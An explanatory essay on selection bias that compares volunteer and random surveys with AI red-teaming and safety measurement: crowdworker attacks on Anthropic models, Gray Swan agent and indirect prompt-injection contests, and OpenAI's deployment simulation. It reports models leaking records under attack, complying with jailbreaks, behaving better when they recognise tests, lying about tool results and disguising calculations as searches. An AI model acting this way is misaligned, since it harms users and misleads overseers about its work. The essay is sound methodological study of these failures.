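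Bradley and colleagues also calculated an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. For a yes-or-no trait, this is roughly p(1 − p) divided by the square of the error. Since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, an error of 0.17 gives at most about 9 people. Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size was already below 10 in April, 99.99 percent smaller than its actual sample. For the Household Pulse, an error of 0.14 gives at most 13 people. The large samples made the margins of error so small that they almost never included the true rate, while Axios-Ipsos's margins included it in 10 of 11 rounds.

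Weighting did not correct the large surveys' estimates of vaccination. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39 percent of adults. The Household Pulse did weight by education, which raised that group's share from 14 percent to the correct 39, but in late May it still overestimated the vaccination rate by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and sex, to approximate Delphi-Facebook's cruder weighting. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by two points, compared with eleven for Delphi-Facebook at the time. Most of the difference between the two must therefore have come from who answered or from the wording of the question, which differed between the surveys.

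*Big data, big problems*, the reply from the Delphi-Facebook side, argues that the survey was meant to follow trends and that Meng's framework cannot be used to judge how well it did so. Bradley's team answer that the survey got the trend wrong too, since its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. But a constant response ratio would produce much the same pattern, even with no change in the people who answered. With a ratio of 2.2, a true rate of 5 percent appears as about 10 percent, and a true rate of 60 percent appears as 77.

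Comparisons between states went badly for a different reason, which is that the response ratio varied from state to state. If it had been the same everywhere, the states would have stayed in the right order. In March, the rank correlation between Delphi-Facebook's ordering of the states and the CDC's was only 0.31, though it rose to 0.78 by May. Smaller samples can be inaccurate too. Bradley's team looked at three other online surveys of small or medium size, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

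### The case for using volunteers anyway

Random samples have lost some of their advantage since the early 1990s, when more than three-quarters of the people selected for the American household surveys took part. NatCen (2026), which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, assumed a return rate of 19 percent when planning its extra samples in Wales and Northern Ireland for 2025. In Natsal-4, the latest round of the sex survey, the response rate among randomly chosen addresses was 24 percent, according to Natsal (2026). A second part of Natsal-4 used a randomly recruited panel, and its response rate was about 6 percent, counting people who had declined to join the panel as non-respondents.

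If 6 percent of the people sampled answer a survey, and 15 percent of those who answer report some behaviour, the true rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 1 to 95 percent. That range is hardly narrower than the one for Hite's questionnaire. A defender of random sampling can no longer rely on the response rate to limit the error, and has to argue that people refused for reasons unrelated to the survey's subject.

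This is often plausible, especially when people join a general panel without knowing what it will ask them. In *Response Rate and Selection Bias in a Sex Survey*, Kontula looked for bias in three national sex surveys in Finland, where response fell from 91 percent in 1971 to 76 percent in 1992 and 46 percent in 1999. He compared what people born in the same years said about their past in each survey. Someone's age at first intercourse does not change, so a shift in a generation's answers would suggest that different kinds of people were replying. He found no evidence of considerable bias. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) reports that randomly recruited online panels give markedly better data than volunteer ones despite very low response rates, partly because they keep out bots and fake respondents.

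They also cost much more. *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes software for correcting volunteer samples, says that official statisticians are exploring web panels and mobile phone data because they are cheaper and faster, though no single correction method suits all such sources. Speed can matter more than accuracy. *Achieving proportional representation in a reproductive health survey through social media* recounts that during Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, the Natsal researchers used a web panel to find out quickly how people's sexual behaviour and need for services were changing, accepting that it could not give reliable population estimates.

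Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans conducted before and after the 2024 presidential election. The polling company YouGov drew a target list from census data and chose the most similar member of its own panel for each person on the list. Before any weighting, the sample still understated Donald Trump's vote, with a typical error of 13 percentage points across the states. The estimate from California's 4,035 respondents was about as accurate as one from 13 people chosen at random, and the estimate from Wyoming's 88 was about as accurate as one from 17. Modelling can sometimes remove much of this kind of bias.

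Chooi then took the average ρ from the same survey in 2016, which had also understated Trump's vote, and used Meng's identity to estimate the error in 2024 and subtract it. The typical error fell to 5 points. Weighting that used the 2024 results themselves left an error of 9 points. The correction needed only information available before the election, but Chooi devised it afterwards. It worked because the bias in 2024 resembled the bias in 2016, and he warns that it may work less well if the bias shifts or the survey's recruitment methods change.

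Elections are unusually good for this because their results show the true rate every few years. Nobody counts affairs, so a researcher correcting a volunteer survey of them in the same way would have to estimate ρ by comparing the survey with a random sample, and any lies told in that sample would affect the correction.

Natsal-4 combines the two kinds of sample. Natsal had planned to interview 10,000 people at random addresses in 2020, but changed the design after the pandemic reduced participation in surveys. Of the roughly 19,000 people in the final survey, 2,019 came from random addresses and 4,700 from the randomly recruited panel. The other 12,268 were web volunteers, including 2,401 in a sample of ethnic minorities, because a random sample of 2,019 would include too few of them for detailed study. Natsal asked the volunteers and the random samples the same questions, so researchers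 can compare their answers, much as Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had advised Kinsey to do.

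## Crowdworkers and contestants paid to make a model fail

A web panel pays its members the same amount whatever they answer. Red-teaming organisers ask people to make an AI system fail, and some pay them for each failure.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid 324 Americans to attack its early language models (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). It recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Neither group earned more for successful attacks. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which came to at least $15 an hour, and the freelancers earned $20 an hour.

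Anthropic told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say offensive or harmful things. It suggested a few topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. After each message, the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. If each reply had a 20 percent chance of being harmful, the worker would see at least one harmful reply 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary user, who would see only one reply.

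The workers made 38,961 attempts, each a whole conversation. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Mechanical Turk workers could earn more by working faster, and some of them reused a single sentence with a word or two changed. Those attempts count as much in the success rate as carefully planned ones. Anthropic also directed 46 percent of the attempts at one of the twelve models because it wanted training data from that model. Any overall rate therefore depends heavily on how easy that model was to break.

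After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35 percent of attempts succeeded. Three other workers rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with two of the models. Agreement among all four raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to as much as 0.55 when they also left out the worker who had made the attempt. Other raters might well have produced a noticeably different success rate.

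The exercise was better suited to comparing models, because Anthropic assigned workers to them at random and did not tell the workers which model they had. Even so, some comparisons depended on the measure or the type of test. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones by the workers' ratings, but an automated harmfulness score showed that, among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to break. Showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation had made its replies less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it made no clear difference against the crowdworkers.

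The workers also missed some weaknesses. None of them asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the workers' data. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans.

### Prize contests

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, invited the public to attack 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI companies sponsored the contest. The models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Contestants pursued assigned goals in 44 simulated settings, such as getting an AI medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that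 almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The organisers also give an average success rate of 12.7 percent, which is higher because it counts successes per user session, and a session could apparently include several attempts.

The prizes totaled $171,800 and rewarded people for succeeding often, quickly or first. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the first 50 newcomers to succeed would each get $100, and the ten people with the most successes would get fast-tracked job interviews. An automated judge decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and contestants could appeal to human experts. They had good reason to appeal only when the judge ruled that they had failed, so the appeals probably corrected successes misjudged as failures and left the opposite errors in place.

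Gray Swan held a smaller contest in late 2025 to test attacks hidden in the emails, web pages or code that an AI agent reads while working for a user. In the first round, 464 people competed for $40,000, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2 percent (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan had repeated the contest several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection.

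The overall rates in the two contests are close, but the same company ran both on the same platform, and other exercises have produced very different figures. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent up to 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful output from a model, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded, or 63 percent. Another 14 were ambiguous, and counting them as successes would raise the rate to 80 percent. Attempts averaged nearly seven exchanges, which gave participants more chances to succeed than a single message would.

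### What the success rates estimate

Each of these rates estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the particular attackers, goals, models and judge. The rates give no information about how often users try, because everyone in the sample was there to attack. The sample would look the same whether one real conversation in ten was an attempt or one in a million. In terms of the response ratio, k is infinite, because ordinary requests had no chance of entering the sample. Hite's questionnaire could at least have shown that affairs were rare, because faithful wives could answer it too.

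The 2025 contest's success rate of 3.4 percent is therefore compatible with very different failure rates. If real attempts succeed that often, attackers will cause 340 failures per million conversations when one conversation in a hundred is an attempt, but only about one failure per three million conversations when one in 100,000 is.

Real attackers may also succeed more or less often than contestants. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra safety filters. These conditions made success easier than it usually is outside a contest. But the rate is not a strict upper limit, because contestants lost nothing by sending careless attempts, and a patient expert could do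 better than an average that includes them.

### Who joins and what they submit

Like the readers who answered magazine questionnaires, contestants select themselves in two steps. First, people join if they hear about the contest and think they might win a prize or a job, and they are probably better at breaking models than most users. Then they choose which attempts to submit.

In the late 2025 contest, people saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The success rate among submissions was 12.8 percent, four times the rate among all attempts. The unsubmitted attempts resemble the questionnaires that magazine readers threw away because they had nothing to report. But Gray Swan recorded every attempt, so Dziemian and colleagues could calculate the success rate among all of them, while no magazine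 could count the readers who looked at its questionnaire and didn't return it.

The organisers then picked 2,679 successful attacks and tried each again on the contest's models. The success rate rose from 0.5 to 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5 to 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had worked on before, which suggests that their first success was partly luck.

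A magazine reader normally sends in one questionnaire, but a contestant can make thousands of attempts. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active people made about 88 percent of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 settings and against nine models.

This makes the published margins of error too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82 percent, plus or minus 0.14 points, for one group of settings. That margin is right only if the attempts are independent, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A contest with a different 50 enthusiasts could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

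### How instructions change the result

The response ratio in a survey depends partly on how the invitation describes the subject, and red-teaming instructions may have a similar effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others let attackers decide what counted as harm.

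Feffer and colleagues then tested how much such differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions, including those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and Gray Swan's 2025 contest. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable response.

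| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Named only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower kind of harm | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Gave examples | 21.7% |
| Gave no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined harm | 15.1% |
| Did not define harm | 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the kind of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues found that naming a severe physical danger made the most heavily guarded model refuse far more often. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent and then rose to 22.7 percent.

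The results for detail are more reliable than those for examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail themselves, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from. Those sets differed in many other ways too, and with only five it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The attackers were language models, and people might respond to instructions differently. The main patterns held when a more capable model wrote the attacks.

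In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied or divided the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and a typical change in the AI model under attack did so by 1.31. So if two companies give their testers different instructions, a modest gap between the attack success rates may come from the instructions. An exercise may also find little harm of some kind because the organizers didn't ask participants to elicit it.

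### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison between success rates meaningful. The first is that the rates estimate comparable quantities. Comparing the success rate from one try per request with the rate from the best of 392 tries is the same kind of mistake as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

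The second condition is that each rate is a valid measure of what it is supposed to estimate. This can fail when some of the requests are harmless, as with the 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues put to Llama 2 fifty times each. In the original study, some models complied with as many as 52 percent of these requests on the first try, but some of the requests were as innocent as asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activity and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered those two would look less safe than one that refused.

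Judges' mistakes can also make a comparison invalid:

reported rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed against each of two systems, and that the judge is right 80 percent of the time for both. For the first system, the judge labels 76 percent of successes and 16 percent of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46 percent. For the second, it labels 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which two automated judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

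In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. To measure how much judges disagree, they applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same 1,040 responses, half from Meta's Llama 2 and half from its Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge and the model. With one judge, the rate was higher for Llama 2, at 4.4 percent against 1.9, though that gap could have been chance. With another, it was higher for Llama 3, at 7.7 percent against 3.5. When one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, the rates were 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3, a difference that could also have been chance.

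The judges agreed with one another on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but nearly all of those were obvious failures. Of the 48 responses that the researcher labelled as successes, 39 were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. Some disagreements came from different definitions. One judge had no category for misinformation, so it missed many successes that involved fake news. Others came from mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 percent if only 5s did.

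Large differences remained when the judge changed. By all eight judges' rulings, a second method of attack succeeded more often than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. In the late 2025 contest, the gap between 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real too, since the second rate is 17 times the first and most rulings relied partly on an automatic check of what the agent had done. The gap between 1.0 and 1.3 percent for two other Claude models is much less certain. Contestants could switch freely between models, so the two may have faced attackers of different skill.

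### Finding weaknesses and measuring their frequency

Many red-teamers would reply that they are looking for weaknesses, not measuring how common failures are. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming prompts. They note that such prompts are meant to provoke failures rather than record natural use. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming serves as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Unusually skilled attackers are an advantage for that purpose. A company that learns its agent can be made to leak medical records should fix the flaw, however rarely anyone would have found it.

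Some published claims stay within this aim. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that contestants in the late 2025 contest found at least one successful attack against every model. The Decoder's headline about the earlier contest, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, is similar, and the article gives the numbers of attempts and successes.

In the conclusion of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues write that they "consistently observe near-100% attack success rates" and that these are not just rare edge cases. That figure comes from 4,700 attacks that they selected from the contest's successes with a stricter judge, and it counts a goal as reached if any of several attacks works. With one attack per goal, the models failed on 20 to 60 percent of goals, and most approached 100 percent only after ten attacks. The published abstract correctly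 attributes the figure to the selected attacks.

In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the organisers said "we had 100% success rate on all the agents". This is true in the sense that contestants reached every goal at least once, but more than 96 percent of the attempts in the contest failed. A listener could easily take the 100% figure to mean that attacks nearly always work.

Dziemian and colleagues are more careful, warning that their results do not show how often attacks happen in the real world or how secure a model is in real use. They also write that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, but that depends on how many of those inputs contain an attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages a day, and attacks on it succeed 0.5 percent of the time. The agent will fail about once every 20 days if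 one input in 100 contains an attack, but about once every 55 years if one in 100,000 does.

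## Selected prompts, volunteered chats and random traffic compared at OpenAI

Tests with paid attackers can measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often ordinary use goes wrong. In OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, Williams and colleagues measured the latter using random samples of real conversations. They also tested the same models on two substitutes that were easier to obtain: prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models failed on them, and chats that volunteers had given to researchers. They then compared the results with what happened in real traffic after each release.

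### How the simulation works

The researchers cut off each sampled conversation after a randomly chosen user message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Graders built on another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, check whether each reply breaks a given rule. The forecast is the share of replies that do. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

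The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The 1.3 million conversations include about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of its three predecessors, going back to August 2025.

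Each simulation covers only one reply. The user's earlier messages were reactions to the old model's replies, and the conversation might have gone differently with a new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Using real conversations also reduces one kind of reporting error. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, much as some husbands deny an affair when interviewed in front of their wives. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled almost all transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

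### Prompts that had caused trouble before

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each new model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for "challenging prompts", conversations from real traffic that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The study's rates for average traffic show how large the difference is.

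| Type of failure by GPT-5.4 | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies | Challenging prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 61 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9% | 180 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,230 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 3.4% | 280 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
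| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 350 |

As response ratios, the gaps range from about 65 for sexual content to nearly 1,500 for violence, compared with 13 to 18 for Hite's survey. Dividing every figure by the same number would not correct them. For example, dividing by 330, the right number for harassment, would give 51 violent failures and 20 sexual ones per 100,000 replies. Violence would then seem two and a half times as common as sexual content, when it is an eighth as common.

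The ratios differ because each combines two effects. A set of prompts about violence leaves out all the traffic on other subjects, and its prompts are harder than most requests about violence. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose that one message in 100 concerns violence and one in 30 concerns sex, and that all failures of each kind come from those messages. The model then fails on 1.4 percent of the messages about violence, and its 16.9 percent failure rate on the challenging prompts is 12 times as high. It fails on 3.3 percent of the messages about sex, and the challenging prompts only double that rate. There is no reason to expect either effect to be the same size for every subject.

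The ratio also changes from model to model. For hate, it was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that developers work on the failures they know about, so a new model can improve more on familiar prompts than on others. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, a drop OpenAI listed as statistically significant. In real traffic, the rate fell only from about 13 to 11 per 100,000.

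The zero for extremism may partly reflect a small set of prompts. Later models scored 92.5, 96.2 and 98.1 percent on this test, which fits a set of 53 prompts. If GPT-5.4's true failure rate on such prompts were 2 percent, more than 400 times its rate in real traffic, it would still pass all 53 about a third of the time.

### Differences in units and graders

Differences in measurement explain little of these gaps. Both columns count failing replies, one per 100,000 replies in real traffic and the other as a percentage of a chosen set. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. Those graders had changed since GPT-5's release, so the researchers recalculated GPT-5's scores to make them comparable with the newer ones.

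Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block a reply, could lower the rates in real traffic, but they cannot explain why the rate of harassment on challenging prompts was 330 times as high. Before the release, OpenAI published forecasts from random traffic that left out these safeguards. The forecast for harassment was 46.6 per 100,000, lower than the 63.4 in the table.

OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than these forecasts, because the safeguards would stop some bad replies. The real rates were higher in ten of the eleven categories, though only slightly for violence. The largest proportional gap was for extremism, where the forecast was 0.9 and the real rate was 4.6.

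The scores can still depend heavily on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, revises the scores of older models, lowering GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing from 16.3 percent to 1.0 percent. It also reports a 13.2 percent failure rate for GPT-5.5 on hate, but OpenAI traced that score to requests to translate offensive text, which do not break its rules.

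### Correcting each category separately

Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction than a single factor. For each category, they plotted the logarithm of the real rate against the logarithm of the rate on challenging prompts for the three earlier models. They then fitted a line to the three points and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast.

The correction worked fairly well in the seven categories where the model had failed on at least one challenging prompt, with forecasts wrong by factors of 1.1 to 2.1. For harassment, it gave 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the real 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. It did badly in the two categories with no failures, predicting 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the real rate was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, where the real rate was 4.6. The simulation was more accurate than the correction in six of the nine categories,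 and its largest error was a factor of 3.5, for extremism.

A company can make this correction only if it already knows the real rates for several earlier models. It can get those rates only by sampling its traffic, so outsiders who have only the published scores cannot make the correction.

Challenging prompts are still an efficient way to study failures. At the observed failure rate, 100 challenging harassment prompts would yield 21 failures, while a random sample would need about 33,000 replies to yield as many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still reports results on challenging prompts, with the same warning about average traffic.

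### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

Before a release, a company may care less about a failure's exact rate than about whether the failure is becoming more common. OpenAI uses challenging prompts in its launch decisions, so it matters whether the failure rate on those prompts at least rises or falls with the actual rate.

Williams and colleagues looked at nine categories of harmful content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

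Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero and the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, that would happen about one time in 32. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

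In the 14 cases with smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing. The simulation got 8 right and the challenging prompts got 9.

Scores on the challenging prompts also depend on the system card. In the March card, the failure rate for hate rises from 2.1 percent for GPT-5.2 to 5.7 percent for GPT-5.4, which matches the rise in real traffic. In the April card, it falls from 7.3 to 5.7 percent. The direction of change for sexual content involving minors reverses in the same way. With the April scores, two of the seven correct predictions would have been wrong.

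The simulation has an advantage here because it compares the old and new models on similar conversations, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Among the larger changes, it was wrong only about sexual content, predicting that the rate would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 when it actually rose from 53 to 89.

### No overall gain over the previous model's rate

The simplest forecast for a new model is that it will fail as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to be more accurate than this forecast, but for GPT-5.4 it was not more accurate overall.

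| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 from challenging prompts | Forecast for GPT-5.4 from simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | | 1.7 | 35.2 |

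The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of failures was under that forecast, so the common failures counted most. The simulation's score gained a lot from predicting the rise in lying about tools, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the better average score.

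It did better when the real rate had changed more. In the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than the old rate in eight. In the other nine, it was more accurate in only three, since the old rate is already a good estimate when little has changed.

The previous model's rate also comes from a random sample of real traffic, so this result is not evidence against random sampling. A company that already samples its traffic has a good forecast for most failures, and needs simulation mainly to find the few whose rates will change.

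The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was closer to the real rate than the simulation's prediction was.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release. The users and the model were the same as in the real traffic, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors appeared here too, so the sample of conversations was not their main cause. Without the errors from the simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from the version that served real users, and they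 say they have since fixed the problem.

OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases and all 20 categories. Some of that error is due to chance, particularly for rare failures. The forecast of 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000 was probably based on two or three replies in a sample of about 200,000.

### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, around the time of its release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the real failure counts until the next day, so the April forecasts were still blind to the outcome.

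After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in the code behind the forecasts from challenging prompts, and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version of the forecasts | Chance of a result this good if simulation were no better than challenging prompts | Same, compared with the previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 13% | 64% |
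| 20 April | 0.6% | 20% |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 4.7% | 66% |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of adjusting the results in its favour. But the evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than challenging prompts do is weaker than it appears from the April figure. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, even though it falls below the usual 5 percent threshold.

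A second test on a new model would help, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison of the company's forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, with the real rates. The card does show progress on the problem behind the calculator-hacking error. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty.

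The same card contains a new disagreement between the two methods. The simulation predicts that sexual content will rise by 40 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts falls slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percent.

### WildChat's volunteers

People outside OpenAI cannot sample its private conversations. The nearest public substitute that Williams and colleagues tested is WildChat, a collection of about a million chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could share their chats. The chats came from 204,736 internet addresses, with about 22 percent of them in the United States, 16 percent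 in Russia and 10 percent in China.

The organisers acknowledge that this is a convenience sample. They expected it to over-represent the IT community and users of the Reddit forums where people had posted links to the site. They also thought that anonymity might attract people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5 percent of user messages as toxic, and 3.7 percent were flagged by both. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 89 percent were sexual.

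Other public collections of chats give very different rates. OpenAI's classifier alone flagged 6.05 percent of user messages as toxic in WildChat, 3.08 percent in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chats, and 0.16 percent in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. People probably leave out embarrassing chats when they choose which ones to share. If all three groups of users behaved alike in private, the response ratio for toxic messages would have to be about 40 times as high in WildChat as in ShareGPT.

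A small group of users can also have a large effect on such a collection. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven well-known jailbreaks, texts that people share online to get a chatbot to ignore its rules. At most 1,297 users sent them. Depending on the jailbreak, a classifier flagged the replies to between 16 and 71 percent of the attempts. These success rates come from people pursuing their own aims, unlike contest results, but they cover only copied jailbreaks used on models from 2023 and 2024.

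### How well the volunteered chats predicted failures

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 random WildChat conversations. The failure rates in these replies differed from those in real traffic by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat failure rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

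That is a good result for volunteered chats two or three years old, and much better than the uncorrected rates from challenging prompts. One reason is that nobody chose the WildChat conversations because a model had failed in them. Another is that the volunteers supplied only the requests, while the new models wrote the replies. Whether a model invents a fact while helping with an essay may have little to do with why the person used a free chatbot. WildChat would probably be a worse guide to the misuse rate, because anonymity directly affects what people are willing to ask for.

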